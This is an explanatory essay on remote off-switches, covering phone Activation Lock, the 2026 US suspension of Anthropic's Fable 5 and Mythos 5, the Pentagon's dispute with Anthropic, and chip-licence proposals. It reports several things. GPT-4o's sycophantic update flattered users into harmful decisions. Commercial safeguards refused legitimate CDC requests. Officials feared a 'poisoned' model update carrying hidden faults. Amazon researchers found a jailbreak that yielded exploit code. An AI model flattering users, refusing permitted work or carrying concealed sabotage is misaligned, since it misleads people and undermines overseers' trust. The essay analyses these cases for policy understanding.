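Until 2013, a thief could erase a stolen iPhone and sell it as if it were new. Apple introduced Activation Lock that September to stop this. The lock comes on automatically when the owner turns on Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, according to the company's *Written Evidence* (2025) to a UK parliamentary committee. Apple then keeps a record on its servers that ties the phone to the owner's account, so erasing the phone doesn't remove the record. Apple tells customers that the phone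 has to check with those servers whenever someone erases it and sets it up again. If the lock is on, setup stops until someone enters the owner's account password.

Google added a similar lock, factory reset protection, to Android in 2015. After a reset, the phone requires the previous owner's login. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that this lock is on by default.

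Owners can also send a stop command, such as Apple's Lost Mode, which locks the phone and disables its payment cards. Thieves block the command by wrapping phones in foil, but foil doesn't defeat Activation Lock, because an erased phone must contact Apple before anyone can use it. A phone already in use doesn't have to keep renewing its permission, so an outage at Apple would mainly affect people setting up a phone at the time.

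### The laws of 2014

Minnesota passed the first American "kill switch" law in May 2014. Despite the name, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* requires only that new smartphones come with free anti-theft software or be able to download it, and doesn't say what the software has to do. It also made stolen phones harder to sell by requiring dealers in used phones to record each seller's identity and pay by cheque or electronic transfer.

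California's law, SB 962, is much more specific. Under *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017), a smartphone made since July 2015 must prompt its user during setup to enable a lock. The lock must survive a factory reset and stop anyone else from calling, texting or going online with the phone, except to reach the emergency services. The owner must be able to unlock the phone again, and only the owner or someone the owner chooses may turn the feature off. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without such a lock risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500.

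Apple already offered a lock, but a law could put one on nearly every phone. The California Assembly's *Bill Analysis* (2014) compares phone locks to vaccination, which can stop a disease from spreading once 80% to 95% of people are vaccinated. If nearly every phone had a lock, thieves would expect to end up with a useless phone, and even the few unlocked phones would be safer.

Much of the mobile industry opposed the bill. Sixteen companies had already promised to put free anti-theft tools on new phones by the same date, and opponents argued that a state mandate would take away customers' choice and create problems for manufacturers selling nationwide. They also warned that phones could become "permanently inoperable", although by June the bill required a reversible lock. The bill first fell two votes short in the state Senate. NDTV reported that later amendments led Apple and Microsoft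 to drop their opposition, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill in August.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, argued in a letter to the Assembly, *SB 962 (Leno)* (2014), that the bill didn't make clear who could activate the switch, and that attackers and police could exploit it too. The group had in mind BART's shutdown of mobile service in 2011. It also feared that a mandate would favour the manufacturers' own locks over better ones from other companies.

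The bill addressed government use by applying California's court-order rule for communications shutdowns to any official request to interrupt service through the lock. The EFF still objected because the rule was due to expire at the end of the decade, while the switch would remain in every phone. In 2017 the legislature moved the rule into the state's Penal Code. There seems to be no publicly known case of California police using the lock against a phone's owner. But Apple and Google run the servers that check the lock, so a court order to them is conceivable.

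### Did phone theft fall?

In June 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published the first comparisons. Samsung's phones are useful for comparison because they had no kill switch for much of the period.

| City | Periods compared | Apple devices | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Six months before and after September 2013 | Robberies down 38% | Up 12% |
| London | Six months before and after September 2013 | Thefts down 24% | Up 3% |
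| New York | January to May 2013 and 2014 | Robberies down 19%, thefts from the person down 29% | Up over 40% |

In February 2015, city officials reported that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the 12 months after Apple introduced the lock. They also reported that smartphone thefts in London had halved.

All of this happened before either state's law took effect in July 2015, so it is evidence for Apple's lock but little evidence for or against the mandates.

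The lock also didn't cause the whole fall. In New York, robberies overall fell by 10% over the same months and thefts from the person by 18%, so robberies and thefts of Apple devices fell only about ten percentage points more than the general trend. San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77% drop in smartphone thefts after it hired more police officers, according to the California Assembly.

The Samsung figures suggest that some thieves moved to phones without a lock, though Samsung was also selling a lot of phones at the time, which would have raised its share of thefts anyway. If thieves did switch brands, they had evidently noticed the lock, but some of the thefts that iPhone owners avoided fell on Samsung owners instead. This probably didn't cancel out the whole benefit, since Consumer Reports estimated that 2.1 million Americans had a phone stolen in 2014, down from 3.1 million in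 2013. These estimates are rough, though. The Assembly's analysis contains two different Consumer Reports figures for 2012, 1.6 million and 2.1 million.

Later evidence on the California law itself is poor. Dion Price, chief executive of Trustonic, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the law cut theft by about half at first, but that the effect faded because nobody ran the system centrally. He gave no data and misdated the law by several years, and his company sells central phone-locking systems. A proper test would compare thefts of the same models in states with and without a mandate, but manufacturers sold the same locked phones everywhere, so there is little to compare.

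### Why London's thieves still wanted iPhones

Londoners reported 64,000 stolen phones in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024. Apple made about 80% of the phones reported stolen to the police, even though 91% of its UK users had Activation Lock. That adoption rate is within the range the California analysis gave for vaccination, yet thefts were still rising. Dealers were paying thieves £300 to £400 for a phone, so they probably didn't expect it to be useless.

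The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, gave Apple and Google the identifying numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Algeria and China, including Hong Kong, each accounted for about 28%. The force estimates that 78% of stolen devices later connected to networks overseas, according to BBC News' *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. The manufacturers put more emphasis on the trade in parts. That market is clearly real, but the phones that reconnected overseas had not been broken up for parts. Apple says a phone's parts can be worth more than the phone, and since 2024 it has extended Activation Lock to some parts, so that those taken from a locked iPhone work less well in another one.

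Some thieves got past the lock by watching someone type a passcode in a bar and then grabbing the phone. With the passcode, they could change the password of the owner's Apple account and turn the lock off. In 2024 Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection, which requires anyone changing that password away from the phone's usual locations to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass another. 9to5Mac reported in June 2026 that other thieves had used illicit software to reset iPhones despite Apple's protections.

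### The dispute over blocking stolen phones

Every phone has an IMEI, a number that identifies its modem. British networks block the IMEIs of stolen phones, but many foreign networks don't. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's technology chief, told MPs that the industry's shared blocklist covers only about 10% of the world's operators, and that coverage is particularly poor in Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. In October 2023 his force had asked Apple and Google to refuse their services to any phone on the list, wherever it was.

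By June 2025 neither Apple nor Google had agreed. Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, said that more than 1,000 people a month impersonate customers to get their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Impersonators might also report someone else's phone as stolen. Wingrove said Google could already block a stolen phone through the owner's account, and that using the networks' list for a new purpose needed an industry-wide discussion.

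The MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were unimpressed. Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, suggested that Apple was stalling because it sold replacements for stolen phones and earned money from the stolen ones once they reconnected. Davis denied that Apple benefited. The police had asked Vodafone about Apple's worry over malicious reports, and Vodafone said it saw no significant abuse of the British blocklist. The police added that a phone blocked by mistake can always be unblocked.

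Apple's concern is still reasonable. Whoever has the account password controls Activation Lock, whereas an IMEI block depends on someone at a network or police force believing a report of theft. This adds a second group of people who can disable a phone. A false report would also do more harm than it does now, because a phone blocked by a British network can still use Wi-Fi and cloud services. Vodafone's experience may not carry over to a stronger block that works worldwide. But none of this explains why Apple and Google couldn't have run a trial in the 20 months since the request, for instance by accepting only reports that the police had checked.

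Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, doubted that IMEI blocking would bring a "step change", since Apple and Google already had account-based locks and people can install apps on some phones without the official store. She also warned that if a lock lowers the price of a stolen phone without making it worthless, gangs may steal more phones to make up for the lost income.

After the hearing, Apple said it was considering how to introduce IMEI blocking. In 2026 the police gave manufacturers until June 1 to make stolen phones unusable, and threatened to ask for legislation if they didn't. In June, Apple and the police announced an agreement to share data on stolen phones. Apple had by then strengthened Stolen Device Protection in the iOS 26.4 update, and believed it had blocked the illicit reset software. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said thieves had failed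 to reset "the vast majority" of the phones stolen in the preceding weeks.

Phone thefts and robberies in London fell from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Between January and August 2026 there were 39,793, which is 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. (The "four-year low" in the title compares August with earlier Augusts. August 2022 was lower still.)

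It is hard to say how much of this was Apple's doing. The fall began in 2025, before the update, and the figures cover every make of phone. TechRadar notes that police had also started using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition. Hello Rayo's *Met team up with Apple and launch special operation* reports a fall of 20.6% for January to May 2026. Combined with the police figures to August, that implies a fall of roughly 16% for June to August, so the decline didn't speed up after the agreement. Thieves may need longer to learn that their buyers have stopped paying, which Price said generally takes six to nine months when a company starts locking its phones.

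### Scrapped phones and locked-out owners

Activation Lock stays on if an owner gives a phone away and forgets to turn it off. Apple won't repair a locked phone or accept it as a trade-in, and a recycler that can't identify the previous owner has no way to ask them to unlock it. The Wireless Alliance, a recycler in Colorado, found that about a quarter of the otherwise reusable iPhones it collected in 2018 were locked, and it had to break them up for parts or scrap. Apple could reduce this waste without helping thieves much, for example by letting recyclers send an unlock request to the registered owner.

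A stronger lock also gives thieves a reason to target the owner. Apple has acknowledged that some victims receive aggressive messages telling them to remove a stolen phone from their account. In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police said that, as phone security improved, criminals were increasingly posing as trusted organisations to get passwords, and in some cases threatening people.

Hijackers have also used the lock against owners. In May 2014 iPhone and iPad owners, many of them in Australia, found their devices locked, with a message from "Oleg Pliss" demanding about $100. The attackers had got into the victims' Apple accounts, probably with passwords stolen from other websites, and used Find My to lock the devices. Owners who had already set a passcode could use it to unlock their devices. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a worse version, in which thieves who had seen a victim's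 passcode took over the victim's Apple account. Some victims lost years of family photographs because they could no longer prove to Apple that the account was theirs.

Stolen Device Protection makes that harder, but it can also lock out the owner. Davis told MPs that his wife had dropped her iPhone on a pebble and broken the camera that recognises her face. The phone stayed locked until she went home, where it would accept other proof of identity.

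Nobody has added up these costs. Most come from forgotten settings and stolen passwords, and better design can reduce both.

### When somebody else holds the switch

Activation Lock does much less damage than the lenders' locks on cars and phones, mainly because the owner, who would suffer from a mistaken lock, decides when to use it. They can reverse it with a password, without waiting for a company to correct its records. Each use normally locks one phone, although a hijacked account can expose all of a person's devices. The lock is also on by default or can be turned on with one tap during setup, so people who never open their settings benefit, and anyone who doesn't want it can opt out.

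The same phones can also carry locks controlled by someone other than the user. Apple says an employer can control Activation Lock on devices it owns through a device management system. Trustonic locks phones for more than 70 networks, shops and lenders in 35 countries, using technology manufacturers have already built in. Price said his company could lock a phone anywhere in the world within 30 seconds of getting a signal to it. He also said that for one customer in Mexico, fraud, theft and missed payments had fallen from 35% of financed phones to less than 1% in 18 months.

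Price wanted Britain to adopt a national version. A public body would record the IMEI of every phone entering the country, each phone would be lockable from the first time it was turned on, and the police could request a block. This might well deter thieves better than Activation Lock, because they could not get around it by forcing the owner to give up a password. But it would create one system able to lock every new phone in the country, and an intruder or a future government could use it on far more than stolen phones. The EFF had raised much the same worry about California's bill, which left the switch with individual owners. Davis told the MPs that no British authority had ever proposed such a system to Apple.

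## What have the first disputes over switching off deployed AI shown?

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model, and by Friday night no customer could use either. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and repair security flaws.

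### From launch to recall in three days

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported its contents in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Newstimes, 2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it but didn't explain why it was necessary.

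According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Companies incorporated abroad count too. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

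Early accounts differed on who issued the order and what it required. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* called it a White House directive, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic described it as an order to suspend access. The text, which Bloomberg published on June 16, imposes a licence requirement, so in theory Anthropic could have applied for licences. But each licence needed individual approval and Anthropic had a huge number of users, so the requirement worked as a ban. The time in these reports, 5:21 p.m., is when the letter arrived, and the requirement took effect immediately.

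Lutnick loosened it in a second letter on June 26. (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places this one week after the first letter, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.) Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos is the version with fewer safeguards, but the government could list its users by name, which it couldn't do for the general public.

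On June 30, Lutnick announced that his department had withdrawn the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. It had been available for three days before going offline for more than 18 days.

### What had Amazon's researchers found?

Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons, so the fullest account of the government's case comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Sacks's view, the jailbreak gave users something close to a working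 cyber weapon, and the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

Anthropic gave a very different account on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

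Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its statement of June 30, gave more detail. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic conceded a little more here than in its first statement. But it also ran the same tasks on weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

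Anthropic had a stake in the result of these tests, but the comparison was the right one to make, since taking one model offline does little good if attackers can get the same help from several others. The comparison is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of a cyber weapon. However, Anthropic issued two statements without answering his claim that it had refused to fix the problem. If that claim is true, the government tried a milder remedy before it chose the broadest one.

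There was a milder remedy than suspension. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic says all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by June 30 were of this kind. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. Users whose requests are blocked get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

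Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, it is hard to see why the models had to be offline while the new classifier was being trained.

It is only partly clear how the report reached the government. According to Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the technique but didn't say who passed on their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from a long suspension. That makes a malicious tip less likely, although Amazon also sells its own AI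 models.

### How an export letter became an off-switch

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

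Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for the order, which also cut off Canadians.

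A bigger difficulty is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export at all. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a copy of the model weights would fit that rule well, but the weights stay on the servers when a user asks Fable a question. A control on the weights alone would therefore not have affected ordinary users, but it would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

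Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the export is the model's answer. The export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working attack might therefore count as technology. This would justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards couldn't reliably prevent them, which the two sides disputed.

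Harvard Law Review finds this theory hard to apply, because Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. It also points out that the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without seeing the weights. In distillation, a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But software engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on deemed exports still exempt finished programs.

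Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, though he was writing on June 15, before the letter was public. He was more bothered that it was "standardless". The letter gave Anthropic and its competitors no way to know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, what evidence it would need, or what fix it would accept. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law didn't require one.

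Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after independent testing, with protection against political favouritism. The company doesn't object to the power itself, but it complained that this order came without a transparent process set out in a statute. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would create such a process.

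The order raised suspicions of political favouritism because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. This evidence is circumstantial, and some facts suggest otherwise. The concern behind the order seems to have come from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government withdrew the controls in less than three weeks. Clear criteria would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like other companies.

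Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued, asking a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the question of whether such an order is legal may stay open until a government issues another one.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". When it was recalled, they lost the newest model but kept the older ones, and after only three days few could have built anything that depended on it. A recall a year after release would have been much more disruptive.

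People who were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities "were stunted" by the suspension. Hendrix notes that many friendly governments had been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Much of that reliance was presumably on an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had announced in April and which the order didn't cover. Neither account gives a figure for how much work stopped. The order was meant to prevent a jailbreak that might have helped people exploit security flaws, but it also slowed down some of the people who repair them. Some of these defenders waited longer than the public for a firm date for regaining access, because on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to Glasswing members abroad.

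Allied politicians were more worried about future cutoffs. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Europeans had already heard that argument after the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost access to his email. This time the US government had, without warning, cut off close allies on the same terms as adversaries.

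Anthropic also made promises to the government. Before it releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presents this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't say whether it was a condition for lifting the controls. Even if it wasn't, a company is in a weak position to refuse such a commitment while its best product is offline.

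The most useful result may be a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily somebody else could find it.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. Such a scale could support a graded response, with a new classifier for minor cases and a recall only for the worst. But companies are writing the scale, and nothing obliges a government to follow it.

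### The Pentagon's opposite fear

On June 5, a week before Lutnick's letter, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to Hendrix, it requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Lutnick's letter then made an American company disrupt other countries' agencies' use of AI in a way the memorandum was meant to prevent for US agencies.

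In March, the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of posing this danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to comply.

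Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

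Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of the model before or during an operation.

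Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, swore that once the company hands its model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see the Pentagon's prompts. The copy doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, Anthropic has to train and supply a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before they approve it. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

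The government offered no evidence against this. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer mentioned a shut-off. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, a new version with hidden faults.

### Why it matters where the model runs

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours. It had sworn that it couldn't switch off the Pentagon's Claude, which was also true because the two models run in different places.

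| Where the model runs | Can Anthropic stop it remotely? | Can Anthropic change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own servers | Yes, by refusing requests | Yes, whenever it likes |
| A commercial cloud service, such as Amazon's | Yes, though the cloud company may have to act too | Yes, by replacing the version on offer |
| The Pentagon's national security systems | No, according to undisputed evidence | Only with a new model that the Pentagon tests and accepts |

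In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and its safeguards refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Nobody in the case showed that Anthropic had caused the refusals on purpose, but the refusals show how a supplier's settings can interfere with official work when an agency uses the ordinary commercial model.

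Running its own copy of Anthropic's model protects the Pentagon from a sudden shutdown, but if Anthropic stopped supplying new models, that copy would fall behind as everybody else's improved, even though it would keep working. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for new models much as foreign air forces depend on American updates for the F-35. Its dependence was much weaker, though, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

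A poisoned update is harder to rule out than a remote switch. The locks on Newag's trains were built into the trains' own software and needed no outside message to work. Similarly, a supplier could in principle train a model to fail or refuse in certain situations, and testers can't try every prompt. This danger exists with any supplier, and the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company, because of its public criticism and its stubbornness in negotiations.

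Open refusal is weak evidence of a plan for secret sabotage, because a company that wanted to sabotage the military would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The Pentagon's behaviour also suggested that it wasn't very afraid of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security as an alternative to banning it, and he wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

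### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the designation was arbitrary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required safeguards. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's regulations also called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic.

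The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He was describing a change made before delivery, which is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic has no remote switch. The judges differed mainly over how much evidence the government needs before it may act on distrust. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

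National security officials have to act on risks they can't prove, and no court should make the Pentagon use a model it doesn't trust. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude in the ordinary way, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. By issuing the designation, the Pentagon also told other companies that Anthropic was a potential saboteur.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels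 that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

### When suppliers switch off customers themselves

AI companies withdrew models and cut off customers for their own reasons well before the government ordered them to. Windsurf, a popular AI tool for programmers, relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

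A business can normally choose its customers, and Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude through their own accounts. But Windsurf had less than a week to find replacement capacity because of a takeover by OpenAI that hadn't happened. The deal collapsed in July, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. Windsurf could lose and regain access without changing how it used Claude. A longer notice period would have protected Anthropic almost as well and disrupted Windsurf's customers much less.

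In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the state or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that the security concern was sincere.

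This rule resembles Lutnick's order, but its reach was much narrower because Anthropic can check who owns a corporate customer more easily than it can check an individual's nationality. Anthropic also announced the rule publicly and gave a clear threshold. The threshold is still crude, because a Singapore office that uses Claude to write marketing copy loses access if its parent company is Chinese, regardless of what the office has done.

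OpenAI's best-known withdrawal was over how the model behaved, not who its customers were. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them absurdly, praising terrible business ideas and encouraging harmful decisions. OpenAI had missed the problem because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial had liked the update. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

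Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Almost nobody lost anything from this graded response, because the company still had a working older version to restore.

OpenAI's control over its hosted models also let it withdraw one that people wanted. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that they had come to depend on the older model for work or companionship, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. They got it back because so many of them complained so loudly. A single customer whose account a supplier closes by mistake has much less leverage.

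## Should an off-switch be built into AI chips?

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not a copy of the weights in somebody else's data centre. Every copy needs chips to run, though, and a leading AI company needs many thousands of expensive ones, most of them designed by one American company, Nvidia. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the off-switch into the chip, where it would work regardless of who owned the chip or which model it was running.

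### How an operating licence would work

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a security module in every high-performance data centre chip. The module is a protected component that blocks the chip unless its software is genuine and up to date. Where the rules required it, the module would also check for an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. An expiring licence would work better against smugglers than a stop command, which they could block by unplugging a cable.

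James Petrie worked out a simple version in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence as a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Then:

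1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the signature is genuine, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If so, it records the serial number as used and adds the new cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance counts down while the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

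Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip. The owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

### What has to hold, and what exists already

An owner who could replace the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, could remove the licence check, so the chip has to reject any firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed. But the manufacturer also signed the firmware from before the licence scheme. To stop an owner from reinstalling that older firmware, the chip needs a counter that records the oldest version it may run and can only go up.

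The list of used licences needs similar protection, or an owner could wipe it and reuse one licence forever. Chips have little memory that is this hard to rewrite. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each licence uses up one bit and a chip has 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the supply to cover five years.

The off-switch also depends on the private keys staying secret. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences for any chip, and someone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that doesn't require a licence.

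Much of this already exists. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used data centre chip, describes signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only prototype would take three months. CNAS points out that iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps.

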